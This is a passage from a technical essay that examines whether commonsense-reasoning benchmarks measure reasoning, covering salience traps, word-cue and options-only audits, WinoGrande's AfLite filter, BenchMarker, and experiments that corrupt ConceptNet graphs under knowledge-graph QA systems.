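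The two columns differ by 6.3 to 16.3 percentage points. Tang describes ten runs per question, but the results list 300 responses per model, which is three per question. Ten runs would probably have produced larger gaps, because each model would have had more chances to answer wrongly. Three runs also make the category scores coarse. Extended thinking lowered Claude Opus 4.6's boat-category score by 6.7 points, which is one response out of 15.

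When the gap is large, one right answer is poor evidence of what a model will do next time. A small gap only means that the model behaves predictably, and it may be predictably wrong, as were the 33 models that never chose "drive" in Wunderlich's ten runs.

### Salience bias

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, July 2026) uses the term "salience bias" to describe how prominent but irrelevant details can make a model miss a basic requirement. Its benchmark, SaliTrap, has 1,145 requests, each with an impossible premise and about six numbers that make it look like a calculation problem. In one, the user asks how many trips a worker will need to move 300 kilograms of sand with an open funnel, and how much it will cost.

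A response succeeds only if it identifies the problem, explains it and declines to do the calculation. This is stricter than the car wash test, where answering "drive" is enough. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models at 54.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 45.5%. Eight models scored below 30%, and MiniMax-M2.7 came last at 8.8%.

These scores are low partly because Wu and colleagues rewrote and selected items until the items made models fail. Four of the models they used for this were also among the 12 they tested. They state that the benchmark exposes weaknesses and does not estimate how often such failures occur in everyday use.

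The responses that mentioned the problem but carried on anyway are more relevant here. GLM-5.1 gave such responses on 44.0% of all items. Wu and colleagues report that it complied 86.2% of the time after recognising the trap, but their formula leaves out the items on which it recognised the trap and declined. With those included, the rate is still high, at about 56%.

Wu and colleagues then took responses of this kind from four models and asked each model about the bare premise, without the numbers or the task. The models identified the impossibility in over 90% of cases. They conclude that models have the relevant knowledge and fail to apply it. For these cases, the selection almost guarantees that conclusion, since the models had already mentioned the problem in their first responses. The experiment provides little evidence about items where a model never mentioned the problem.

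Their prompt experiment is better evidence on that point. When instructed to check first whether the tools and conditions allowed the task, GLM-5.1 failed to object on 0.4% of items, down from 27.1%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 5.0%, down from 43.0%. The models evidently had much of the knowledge they had seemed to lack. But every item in SaliTrap contains an impossible premise, so the results do not show how often the same instruction would make a model object to a reasonable request.

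### Newer models and a famous puzzle

The blogger chorrocks, in *The Carwash Test, Part II*, has repeatedly asked consumer chat apps the question since March 2026, placing the car wash 100 feet away. In the batch of 3 May 2026, 21 of 51 runs failed. With reasoning mode off, GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all gave the same wrong answer, word for word. With it on, only GPT-5.4 still failed.

DeepSeek R1 failed in April and passed in May. In April its visible reasoning reached "drive", then treated the question as a riddle and ended with "walk". In May it again described the question as a riddle but kept the right answer. chorrocks attributes the change to an update, which may be right, but each result is a single run. GPT-5 scored seven out of ten in Wunderlich's test, which shows that the same model can pass one run and fail another.

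Tests in consumer apps document failures that ordinary users will meet, and one wrong answer is enough to refute a claim that a model always applies the precondition. Causes are hard to isolate in these tests because several things change at once. For example, GPT-5.2 with reasoning off failed in OpenAI's app and passed in Microsoft Copilot, but chorrocks had also used a longer prompt in Copilot that told the model to rely on its own reasoning.

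Published car wash results for the newest models (GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4) are hard to find. The nearest substitute is SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 multiple-choice trick questions about space, time and social situations. Around the end of 2025, Gemini 3 Pro Preview led SimpleBench's leaderboard with 76.4%, below the 83.7% average of nine human participants. In June 2026, Doroshenko reported a new top score of 81.9% for Claude Fable. A leaderboard from autumn 2026, reproduced by the website Tabbit, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5%. Both scores are above the human average, though nine people is a small comparison group.

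A right answer to the car wash question is weaker evidence of reasoning now than it was in February 2026. The question, the answer and the standard explanation are widely available online, and newer models may have learned them in training. Claude models did well in the May batch, but chorrocks could not rule out that they had learned the answer this way.

An assistant that searches the web can find the answer without having learned it beforehand. On a later page from Opper, Sonar Pro recommends taking the car because the car has to be at the car wash, and it cites the AI car wash test in support. A few months earlier, the same model had based its argument on calories. Its new explanation would pass any check for naming the precondition, but Sonar Pro may have taken it directly from an article about the puzzle.

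New wordings, such as the boat and the repair dock, help detect memorisation until they become well known too. A minimal pair is a more reliable test. If the second version adds that the car is already at the car wash, a model that has only memorised the puzzle will still answer "drive".

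## Audits of test items: what word cues and answer options give away

A shortcut that works across a whole test relies on a pattern in the test's items. For example, if the word "not" appears more often in right answers than in wrong ones, a program can beat chance by choosing answers that contain "not". Researchers look for such patterns by counting words, or by testing how well a model does when given only the answer options.

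### Counting cues

Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, defined three measures for a cue, which can be any word or pair of words:

- applicability is the number of items in which the cue appears in one option but not in the other;
- productivity is the share of those items in which the option with the cue is right;
- coverage is the applicability divided by the total number of items.

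Take an invented test of ten items with two options each, and the cue "was".

| Where "was" appears | Items |
| --- | --- |
| Only in the right option | 4 |
| Only in the wrong option | 1 |
| In both options | 2 |
| In neither option | 3 |

The applicability is 5, the productivity is 4/5 or 80%, and the coverage is 5/10 or 50%. A program that picks the option with "was" where it can, and guesses elsewhere, will get 4 of the five applicable items right and on average 2.5 of the others. That makes 65%. For any test with two options,

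accuracy = coverage × productivity + (1 − coverage) × ½

A productivity well below 50% is just as useful, because the program can choose the answer without the word. The pattern may be luck in a test this small, since five coin flips give at least four heads almost one time in five.

Niven and Kao applied the measures to a test in which a model must find the unstated assumption behind an argument. If the argument is that you should take an umbrella because it is raining, the right assumption would be that getting wet is bad, and the wrong one that getting wet is good. In the real items, "not" had a productivity of 61% and a coverage of 64%, so the formula gives an accuracy of 57% from that word alone.

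Niven and Kao then tested BERT, a 2018 language model that researchers would fine-tune (train further) on examples from each test. BERT's best run scored 77%, three points below the average for people without training in the task. Its best run still scored 71% when it was given only the two assumptions and no argument. Finally, Niven and Kao added a copy of each item with the claim negated, so that the wrong assumption became the right one and every word occurred equally often in right and wrong assumptions. BERT's best run fell to 53%, so cues explain almost all of its original result on this test.

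### COPA with its cues balanced

The evidence from COPA, the cause-and-effect test mentioned earlier, is more mixed. COPA has 1,000 items, half for training and half for testing. In one item, a man has broken his toe, and the model must choose whether the cause was "He got a hole in his sock" or "He dropped a hammer on his foot."

Kavumba and colleagues (2019), in *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever*, counted the cues in the training half. The word "a" had the highest coverage, 21.2%, with a productivity of 57.5%. "The" had a coverage of 17.0% and a productivity of 38.8%, so it pointed to the wrong option. By the formula, using either word alone gives an accuracy of only about 52%. But RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, can combine many weak cues, and it reached 59.6% when trained and tested on the options alone.

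To remove these cues, five fluent English speakers wrote a second premise for every training item that made the wrong option right. For instance, "The man hid his feet" makes the hole in the sock the better cause. Each option is then right once and wrong once, so no word in it can indicate whether it is correct. Crowd workers answered 97% of a sample from the balanced set correctly, compared with 100% for the original.

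Kavumba and colleagues did not change the test half. They called a test item easy if the options-only model got it right in all three runs (190 items) and hard otherwise (310 items).

| Model | Training set | All | Easy | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | Original, 500 items | 76.5% | 83.9% | 71.9% |
| BERT | Balanced, 1,000 items | 74.5% | 74.7% | 74.4% |
| BERT | Balanced, 500 items | 74.3% | 76.8% | 72.8% |
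| RoBERTa | Original, 500 items | 87.7% | 91.6% | 85.3% |
| RoBERTa | Balanced, 1,000 items | 89.0% | 88.9% | 89.0% |
| RoBERTa | Balanced, 500 items | 86.1% | 87.4% | 85.4% |

When trained on the original set, BERT scored 12 points higher on easy items than on hard ones. After balanced training, the gap disappeared and overall accuracy fell by only two points, so BERT had used the cues but could do nearly as well without them. RoBERTa's gap of 6.3 points also disappeared, which I think suggests that it relied on cues too, although Kavumba and colleagues conclude that it does not appear to.

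It is unclear how much balanced training helps on hard items. It raised BERT's score on them from 71.9% to 74.4%, but the balanced set is twice as large as the original. With 500 balanced items the score was 72.8%, and repeated runs varied by about three points.

Balancing also leaves word associations between the premise and the correct answer in place. *Learning to Learn to be Right for the Right Reasons* (2021) reprints a pair in which "My body cast a shadow over the grass" goes with "The sun was rising", and the new premise, "The garden looked well-groomed", goes with "The grass was cut". The words in the options alone no longer give the answer away, but "shadow" still suggests "sun", and "garden" and "well-groomed" still suggest cut grass. Before BERT, programs that only counted how often words from the premise and the options occur together scored up to 71.4% on COPA.

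*Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?* (2022) later provided similar evidence. It shuffled the words inside each COPA option, and RoBERTa still averaged 78%, so much of COPA does not depend on word order. This does not quite prove that the model uses a shortcut, because a person who reads "foot hammer his on dropped he a" can also work out that he dropped a hammer on his foot and reason from that.

### Word association in Winograd items

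The designers of the Winograd challenge tried to exclude items that word association could solve. *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* (Trichelair, Emami and colleagues, 2018) identifies 13.5% of the 273 items, about 37, where there is clear reason to expect one candidate answer to appear with the rest of the sentence more often than the other in ordinary text. One example is "I'm sure that my map will show this building; it is very famous", since people call buildings famous more often than maps.

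They tested language models with the method from *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning* (Trinh and Le, 2018), which replaces the pronoun with each candidate and picks the more probable sentence. A variant counts only the probability of the words after the candidate. With that variant, the larger of two GPT-2 models answered 91.9% of the associative items correctly and 65.7% of the others.

The gap is large, but few items are associative, so leaving them out lowers GPT-2's overall score only from 69.2% to 65.7%, which is still far above chance for 236 items. Associations that people can spot explain some of the result, but most of it remains unexplained.

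Trinh and Le interpreted their own results more favourably, as a sign of a good grasp of commonsense knowledge. They calculated which words most favoured the right candidate, and in 97 of 133 items the top two included the word that decides the answer ("big" in the trophy sentence). But finding the decisive word does not show whether the model reached the answer by inference or by association, because "famous" would probably rank first in the map sentence too.

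### WinoGrande's filter

People can only remove the associations they notice. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, therefore had a program look for the rest. Crowd workers wrote 77,000 questions in the Winograd style, and other workers approved 53,000 of them. The researchers then ran a filter called AfLite:

1. Fine-tune RoBERTa on 6,000 of the questions, set those aside, and use the model to turn each remaining question into a list of numbers.
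2. Train 64 simple classifiers to predict the right option from these numbers, each on a different random selection of 10,000 questions, and test each classifier on the rest.
3. Score every question by the share of these predictions that were right.
4. Remove the 500 questions with the highest scores, as long as the scores are at least 75%.
5. Repeat until fewer than 500 questions qualify.

Of about 47,000 questions, 12,282 remained. People answered 94.0% of the final test correctly, and RoBERTa answered 79.1%. Given only the words next to the blank, BERT scored 51.9% and RoBERTa 50.0%, so local word association no longer helped.

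The filter found patterns that word counts miss. One pair it removed is about a monkey who loved some balls but ignored some blocks because he found "them" exciting in one version and dull in the other. A program can solve both versions by matching the pleasant word to what the monkey loved and the unpleasant word to what he ignored. In a pair that the filter kept, Robert woke at nine and Samuel at six, so "he" had less time to get ready for school in one version and more in the other. Neither name comes with a pleasant or unpleasant word.

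Whether the monkey pair deserved removal is debatable. Finding the balls exciting is a motive for playing with them, so explanatory inference also leads a reader to the right answer. AfLite removes questions whose answers are predictable from RoBERTa's embeddings, and that predictability could come from a sound inference as well as from a shortcut.

The training results fit this worry. RoBERTa reached 79.1% after training on about 41,000 questions, most of which the filter had removed from the final set. After training only on the 9,248 filtered questions, it did no better than chance. The smaller training set cannot explain the drop, because RoBERTa reached 74.7% after training on about 10,000 questions from the unfiltered collection. RoBERTa evidently learned something from the removed questions that helped on the filtered test, and this is unlikely to have been only patterns the filter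 had eliminated.

Data filtered with one model is also a doubtful basis for comparing that model with others, because the filter removes the questions that model answers easily. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) raises the question of fairness and cites mixed evidence on training with adversarial data. Models trained on AfLite-filtered data did better on datasets from other sources, while models trained on questions that people wrote to make a model answer wrongly did worse on them.

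### From fine-tuning to prompting

Scores on these tests rose quickly. In the 2016 Winograd contest, no system did much better than chance. By November 2019, RoBERTa had scored 90.1% on the original items after fine-tuning on WinoGrande, and the same training helped it reach 90.6% on COPA. Sakaguchi and colleagues warned that part of these gains might come from biases in the older tests. According to Kocijan and colleagues, Douglas Hofstadter predicted in 2011 that the Winograd challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" but no understanding.

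Researchers then began prompting models, sometimes with a few solved examples, instead of fine-tuning them. Chang and Bergen (2023), in *Language Model Behavior*, point out that fine-tuned models tend to pick up accidental links between wording and right answers in the training data. A current chat assistant is not normally fine-tuned on COPA, so a cue count, such as the frequency of "a" in COPA's training half, is little evidence of how it answers. It may still have learned associations from ordinary text about what a right answer looks like, and researchers have to test the model itself to find them.

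### Answering without the question

The usual partial-input test removes the question and asks the model to choose from the options alone. If researchers have access to the model's probabilities, they can also pick the option to which the model assigns the highest probability without the question.

With four options, random guessing scores 25% on average. But if C is the most common right answer, at 28% of the items, always choosing C scores 28%. Researchers call this the majority baseline, and a model needs to score above it.

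Testing a model on the answer options alone cannot detect a synonym shortcut that depends on the story. In the invented story about Priya, the synonym rule links "grateful" in the options to "thankful" in the story, so the shortcut is unavailable when the story is removed. A model that scores at chance on the options alone may still answer the whole item by a synonym step or by lexical overlap, so a chance score does not show that the item requires an explanatory inference.

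Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four open models only the answer options from three tests: ARC (school science), MMLU (57 subjects, many at college level) and HellaSwag (everyday events). Each prompt included 5 to 25 solved examples. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, the model beat the majority baseline by a statistically significant margin. LLaMA-2 had the largest gain, 33 points on HellaSwag.

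They then tested three explanations.

The models might have memorised the test. To check, the researchers showed each question with four identical copies of the right answer, with blank options, or with no options, and asked for the letter of the right answer. Only a model that remembered the letter could do well, and none did much better than the baseline. This test would not detect a model that recognised the wording of the right answer from its training data but did not remember the letter.

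A model might instead find some options more believable than others. The researchers showed it one option at a time and asked whether it was correct. If the model accepted two options including the right one, it scored 1/2, the expected score from guessing between them. If it accepted none, it scored 1/4, and if it accepted only wrong ones, it scored 0. On ARC and MMLU, the models scored lower this way than when they saw all the options together, so they seem to have compared options with one another. On HellaSwag, two of the three models in this comparison scored higher when shown one option at a time.

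The last possibility is that a model works out the missing question. Balepur and colleagues asked the models to guess the question and then answer it, and the models did about as well as when they answered from the options directly. They also examined 43 ARC items in which LLaMA-2 had chosen the right answer and had guessed a question that one of the options answered. In 42% of these, the guess meant the same as the original question.

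### HellaSwag

HellaSwag is worth examining closely because developers still report scores on it for new models. Each item describes the start of an event and asks which of four endings comes next. In one item from its predecessor, SWAG, a woman sits at a piano, and the right ending is that she sets her fingers on the keys. In both tests, people wrote the right endings and language models generated the wrong ones.

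That difference in origin was already a problem for SWAG, where BERT could apparently pick out the ending a person had written. When Trichelair and colleagues gave BERT only the endings, it chose the right one 70.0% of the time, compared with 80.9% when it also saw the beginning.

In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) tried to prevent this by generating many wrong endings and repeatedly selecting those that fooled the models of the time. People scored above 95% on the resulting items, while the best models scored below 48%. The protection did not last, as LLaMA-2 later scored 58.5% when given only the endings, higher than any model Zellers and colleagues tested had scored with the whole item.

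*Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) argues that an item does not test commonsense reasoning, here meaning inferring the ending from the beginning, if the plausibility or grammar of the endings is enough to identify the correct one. It also criticises items whose text makes no sense.

Another way to test this is to replace the beginning with unrelated text and count how many of a model's answers stay the same. A high share of unchanged answers shows that the beginning was often unnecessary, but not that the model ignored it when it was there. For example, if a model gets 90% of the items right with the proper beginning and 60% without it, at least 50% of its answers must be the same in both conditions, because it is right both times on at least half the items.

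### When the question comes back

Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested whether models rely on the answer options even when they can also see the question. For this they wanted pairs of questions with the same two options but different right answers. With the options "the sun" and "the rain", for example, one question might ask what dries a wet pavement and the other what wets a dry one. A model that considers only the options cannot score above 50% on such pairs.

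Writing good pairs is slow, so Balepur and Rudinger searched for them among 7,611 existing questions from six test sets, including CommonsenseQA and SocialIQa. They linked two questions if the right answer to each meant nearly the same as a wrong option of the other. They then used an algorithm to choose as many links as possible without using any question twice, which produced 820 questions. In a sample of these pairs, three doctoral students found the wrong options more plausible than those in randomly formed pairs.

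Twelve models answered both the full collection and the 820 questions. If a model had ranked high on the full collection because of what the answer options gave away, it should have ranked lower on the 820 questions. None dropped markedly. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.88 with five solved examples in the prompt and 0.91 with ten. A tau of 0.88 means that about 62 of the 66 possible pairs of models were in the same order on both tests.

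Balepur and Rudinger conclude that the models do not rely on options-only shortcuts when they are given the question. Their results are strong evidence against some models ranking highly because of these shortcuts. They are weaker evidence about how any single model answers, because the ranking might not change if all twelve models relied on the options to the same degree.

A model that gets 80% of the paired questions right must get both halves right in at least 60% of the pairs, and its answers in those pairs must have depended on the question. Even so, the model may have used the question only to match words. It could get from "What makes things wet?" to "the rain" by association as easily as by causal reasoning.

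### Guessing the missing question

Newer models write out their reasoning, which gives researchers some idea of how they choose answers without seeing the question. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tested 12 models on 1,000 items each from ARC, MMLU and a graduate-level test called SuperGPQA. When shown only the answer options, all the models scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC.

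Reasoning before answering raised accuracy in at least 25 of 36 combinations of model and test when models saw the whole item, but in only 15 of 36 when they saw the options alone. Making GPT-5 Mini reason for longer produced only a slight gain in its options-only score. One might expect a larger gain if options-only scores came from a cue that careful study of the options reveals.

The researchers sorted 180 chains of thought from ARC, half of them with right answers, by the strategies they contained.

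| Strategy | Example from a chain of thought |
| --- | --- |
| Recalling facts about an option | Needing energy to survive is a universal truth |
| Eliminating false options | Spiders eat insects, not grass |
| Noticing patterns | Three of the options are non-renewable resources |
| Guessing the question | It probably asks how to ensure reliable results |
| Using a shallow cue | 1.5 is the "messiest" number |

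A sixth label marked the rare cases where the reasoning did not support the chosen answer. Only this label and the one for shallow cues predicted wrong answers. Balepur and colleagues regard the other four strategies as less of a problem because they draw on abilities the tests are meant to measure, or on other abilities beyond those.

When a model guessed the question on ARC and then answered correctly, its guess matched the original in meaning 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it answered wrongly. On MMLU the figures were 77% and 13%. No guess repeated the original word for word, which is evidence against simple memorisation, though the researchers do not rule out leaked test items.

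The models may have found the answer because they recovered the question, or they may have chosen the answer first. Suppose a model picks "the rain" for some other reason and then makes up a question to go with it. That question will probably resemble the real one if "the rain" is right and differ from it if not. The same gap would therefore appear even if the guessed question had no influence on the choice.

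Which reading is right depends on how far we can trust the written reasoning. Balepur and colleagues checked this in three ways. Models gave the same answer with reasoning as without it far more often than chance would predict. GPT-5 correctly identified the option a model had picked from its chain of thought more than 90% of the time. When the researchers planted cues in the options, such as duplicates, the chains of thought mentioned them.

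The checks make the reasoning useful as a clue, and the researchers claim no more than that. An explanation invented after the model chose its answer would pass the first two checks, because it would agree with the answer and leave it unchanged. The third check is better evidence, but even if the model's written reasoning refers to a blatant duplicate, it might omit a subtle preference for longer options. Tests that alter the reasoning itself can provide stronger evidence.

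In one example, the researchers also changed the item. The question was what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the car engine because it was the only option not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model again looked for the odd one out and wrongly chose the glass bottle. The reason it wrote for its first answer was therefore a correct guide to which change would break the shortcut. This is only one item, but the method is good, and the test's makers can also use it to repair the item.

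### BenchMarker

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) automatically audits test items, using the distinction between answering from shallow cues and answering by guessing the question. Three models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet) answer an item from its options without seeing the question, and also guess what the question was. The tool reports a shortcut if the majority answer is right but the guessed question does not match the original. GPT-5, which judges the match, agreed with human labels on 82% of a validation set. Always answering "no shortcut" would have agreed on 64%.

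The share of items counted as shortcuts depends greatly on the definition used. On TruthfulQA, a test about popular misconceptions, the models solved 83% of the items from the options alone, but only 6% counted as shortcuts after the tool excluded the correctly guessed questions. This rate was 23% for SocialIQa and 31% for HellaSwag.

Setting those items aside makes sense for judging whether a test measures knowledge, but it is too generous for judging whether a model reasons about a situation. If the options are to mop up, to taste the food and to run around in the mess, a model can guess from these alone that somebody has spilled something. It may then choose "mop up" for a good causal reason, but its right answer is not evidence that it would have used the facts of the story.

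BenchMarker's audit also compared how ten models did on items with and without a reported shortcut. This time the models saw the question.

| Test set | Shortcut reported | No shortcut reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CommonsenseQA | 70% | 78% |
| SocialIQa | 80% | 80% |
| HellaSwag | 74% | 79% |
| PIQA (physical tasks) | 86% | 92% |

On these four tests, the models did no better on items with shortcuts than on items without them, and across all 12 tests they averaged 77% on both groups. If they had depended on the shortcuts, they should have done better on the items that contain them. Removing those items didn't change the ranking of the ten models. The comparison isn't controlled, because items with shortcuts may have other faults that make them harder, which could hide a benefit from the shortcuts.

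Badly written items had a clearer effect on scores. The tool checks items against 19 rules from education research, including that a question should be unambiguous and have only one right answer. On SocialIQa, the models scored 79% on items that broke two or more rules and 97% on the rest. Many of their apparent failures of common sense may therefore be reasonable answers to bad questions. This fits Palta and colleagues' finding that people often rate another option above the official answer. Every HellaSwag item in the sample broke at least two rules.

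Cleaning up a test can reduce one fault while making others more common. In GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up subset of HellaSwag, the share of items with more than one right answer fell from 18% to 4%. But the share with endings that did not fit the beginning grammatically rose from 68% to 79%, and the shortcut rate rose from 31% to 34%.

The three models behind BenchMarker's shortcut reports are not given the question, so the reports show only whether an item can be answered without it. To find out how a model answers the whole item, researchers have to keep the question, change a fact or word that should affect the answer, and check whether the model's answer changes too.

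## Experiments that corrupt the knowledge a model reasons over

If a system answers a question by following facts in a knowledge graph, false facts should lead it to wrong answers. This is easy to test, because researchers can edit the graph without changing the question or the model. Around 2020 several teams built commonsense systems that draw on ConceptNet and show a path through it as the explanation for an answer.

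### KagNet and MHGRN

Unlike COMET-DynaGen, which generates its own inferences, *KagNet* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2019) looks them up in ConceptNet. For each answer option, it finds the concepts from the question and the option in ConceptNet and collects the paths of up to three links between them. It discards about a third of these paths as unreliable. A neural network then assigns weights, called attention, to the remaining paths and to each pair of question and answer concepts. KagNet sums the weighted paths and combines the result with a language model's encoding of the text to score the option.

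Lin and colleagues explain an answer by showing the top one or two paths for each of the concept pairs with the most attention. They describe the system as "transparent and interpretable". It scored 58.9% on CommonsenseQA's official test, against 56.7% for BERT alone. With the stronger RoBERTa, the graph raised accuracy on the development questions only from 77.47% to 77.56%, or about one more correct answer out of 1,221.

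*Scalable Multi-Hop Relational Reasoning for Knowledge-Aware Question Answering* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2020) presents MHGRN, which shows the single path with the most attention. The paper's opening example is a question about a child sitting at a desk, with the answer "schoolroom". The path goes from "child" to "classroom" by an AtLocation link, then to "schoolroom" by a Synonym link, which is reasonable for a question about a place.

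MHGRN's input graph does not label the second link as a synonym link. Before training, Feng and colleagues merged ConceptNet's link types to make the graph denser. They relabeled Synonym as RelatedTo, gave causes and motives the same label, and gave preconditions the same label as the stages of an event. This merging removes much of the difference between explanatory links and synonym links before the model receives the graph.

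The formula for attention reveals a further problem. Leaving out the terms' dependence on the text, it is

attention(path) ∝ exp[f(type of first concept) + Σ δ(link type) + Σ τ(pair of successive link types) + g(type of last concept)]

A concept's "type" indicates only whether it comes from the question, the answer or neither, and the path's attention score does not use the concept in the middle at all. If ConceptNet also linked "child" to "building" by AtLocation and "building" to "schoolroom" by RelatedTo, that path would get exactly the same attention as the one through "classroom", even though the word "classroom" is largely what makes the original path convincing to a reader.

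### Synonym links that switch the meaning

Some paths in ConceptNet make no sense as a whole. Zhou, Schockaert and Shah (2019), in *Predicting ConceptNet Path Quality Using Crowdsourced Assessments of Naturalness*, point out that ConceptNet distinguishes word senses only coarsely, for example by separating the noun "watch" from the verb. A path can therefore reach a word in one sense and continue from it in another.

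They searched for the best path between "lead" and "poison" using a standard rule that prefers paths whose neighbouring words have similar meanings. The result was lead –Synonym– take –DistinctFrom– give –RelatedTo– poison. This path switches from the metal to the verb at its first link, and it doesn't explain why lead is poisonous. KagNet's filter might still not catch such a path, because it scores each link separately and multiplies the scores, and the first two links are correct on their own. "Lead" can mean "take", as in leading somebody to a door, and "take" differs from "give".

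Zhou and colleagues trained a network on people's choices between pairs of paths. The network gave high ratings to the path lead –HasProperty– toxic –RelatedTo– lethal –RelatedTo– poison and to one that runs from "lead" through "toxic" and "toxicant" and ends with a Synonym link to "poison". That Synonym link does no harm because the path has already supplied the relevant property.

### Raman and colleagues' experiment

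A sensible path may still have had no effect on the answer. Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, tested this by corrupting the graph, much as other researchers edit a model's written reasoning. They trained each system on the true graph, froze it so that it could not adapt, corrupted the whole graph, and tested the system again on the same questions. They used five corruptions:

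- swapping exchanges the labels of two randomly chosen links;
- replacement gives a link the label that a separate scoring model finds least plausible;
- rewiring connects the first concept of a link to a concept that was not its neighbour;
- deletion removes all but ten links;
- learned corruption also replaces labels with implausible ones, but a program trained by trial and error chooses the changes, and it earns a reward when the frozen system still answers well.

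In one case, learned corruption changed the link between "print" and "handwritten" from Antonym to NotDesires.

The table gives MHGRN's accuracy with BERT as its language model. OpenBookQA is a test of elementary science with four options per question.

| Graph at test time | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True graph | 68.0% | 57.2% |
| Learned corruption | 67.7% | 55.5% |
| Replacement | 67.6% | 52.2% |
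| Deletion | 67.6% | 51.0% |
| Swapping | 67.3% | 53.4% |
| Rewiring | 67.0% | 52.2% |
| No graph (trained without one) | 62.0% | 53.4% |

On OpenBookQA, no corruption lowered accuracy by more than one point. Even when deletion left only ten links in the whole graph, so that hardly any question can have had a path to follow, MHGRN scored 5.6 points more than the version trained without a graph. Raman and colleagues also replaced the output of MHGRN's graph component with zeros, and accuracy was still 66.4%. So 4.4 of the 6 points that the graph seemed to add did not depend on any facts from the graph at test time.

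The source of those points is unclear. Training with the graph may have changed what the language model learned from the questions. Chance may also have contributed, since 6 points is only 30 of the test's 500 questions. In Feng and colleagues' own experiments on OpenBookQA with RoBERTa, the standard deviation of accuracy across runs was 1.2 points for MHGRN and 2.4 points for the model without a graph.

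On CommonsenseQA, however, each of the four simple corruptions eliminated the 3.8 points that the true graph had added, and three left MHGRN less accurate than the version without a graph. Replacement had already lowered accuracy to the no-graph level when 60% of the links were corrupt. Only learned corruption preserved part of the gain, 2.1 points. MHGRN evidently used the graph's content here, so Raman and colleagues' summary that corruption has "little to no effect on performance" is too strong for CommonsenseQA. The other commonsense system they tested, a simpler path-based network, showed the same difference between the two datasets.

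Learned corruption is also the hardest of the five to interpret. The program searched for labels that kept the system accurate, so it may have found labels that make no sense to people but still lead the frozen system to the right option. It also left the connections between concepts in place. The result shows that MHGRN can do fairly well with labels a person would reject, but not that it ignores labels. The drop after ordinary replacement, which also preserved the connections, suggests that MHGRN does use them.

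The two datasets probably differ because Talmor and colleagues built CommonsenseQA from ConceptNet. The graph is therefore likely to contain something relevant to each CommonsenseQA question, but less likely to contain anything relevant to a question about school science.

### What people thought of the paths

Raman and colleagues also had people rate MHGRN's explanations. They sampled questions that MHGRN had answered correctly and took its top path for each answer option. Three people rated, on scales from 0 to 1, whether each path made sense and whether it was relevant to the question and the option, which the researchers call usability.

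| Paths from | Makes sense | Usability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CommonsenseQA, true graph | 0.360 | 0.081 |
| CommonsenseQA, learned corruption | 0.353 | 0.115 |
| OpenBookQA, true graph | 0.357 | 0.111 |
| OpenBookQA, learned corruption | 0.199 | 0.100 |

Even with the true graph, people found few of the paths useful. But the raters agreed only slightly, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.19 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The choice of paths also lowers the usability scores. A CommonsenseQA question has five options, so four out of five rated paths led to a wrong answer. If every path to a right answer were fully usable and every other path useless, the average would be only 0.2. A score of 0.081 is poor even compared with 0.2, though not as poor as it looks on a scale up to 1.

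On CommonsenseQA, the corrupted paths got a slightly higher usability score than the true ones. With 30 questions per condition, the gap is about five paths out of 150, and the low agreement makes it hard to draw conclusions from it. Raman and colleagues offer another explanation, that ConceptNet itself contains wrong labels and changing labels sometimes "corrected" them. They suggest this may also be why a corrupted graph occasionally gave slightly better accuracy than the true one.

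Noise in the graph also suggests a more favorable explanation of the systems' behavior. A system trained on an unreliable graph may learn to rely on many links, so that no single false link matters much. That would be a sensible way to use bad data, but it would also make any single path a poor explanation of the answer.

### Counting links

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) examined how much of this machinery the systems need in *GNN is a Counter?* They first pruned KagNet, MHGRN and a later system called QA-GNN, removing parts of each network that did not help it. The initial numbers that represent each concept were dispensable, but the part that represents the types of links was hard to remove.

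They then built a much simpler system, the Graph Soft Counter. It gives every link a value between 0 and 1 that depends only on the link's type and on whether its ends come from the question, the answer or elsewhere. It then adds the sum of these values to the language model's score for the option.

Suppose, to simplify, that the counter scores each AtLocation link 0.9 and each RelatedTo link 0.3. An option with one AtLocation link and two RelatedTo links scores 1.5, while an option with four RelatedTo links scores only 1.2. The counter has no information about which concepts the links connect.

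| Added to RoBERTa | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA | Trainable parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 68.7% | 64.8% | |
| KagNet | 69.0% | | 700,000 |
| MHGRN | 71.1% | 66.9% | 547,000 |
| QA-GNN | 73.4% | 67.8% | 2,845,000 |
| Graph Soft Counter | 74.5% | 70.3% | 3,000 |

An even simpler version, which feeds raw counts of each kind of link into a small network, scored 74.1% on CommonsenseQA. The soft counter did best when it used only the concepts in the question and the answer option, without intermediate concepts. The soft counter's lead over the larger systems is smaller on CommonsenseQA's official test, where it scored 76.2%, compared with 76.1% for QA-GNN and 75.4% for MHGRN.

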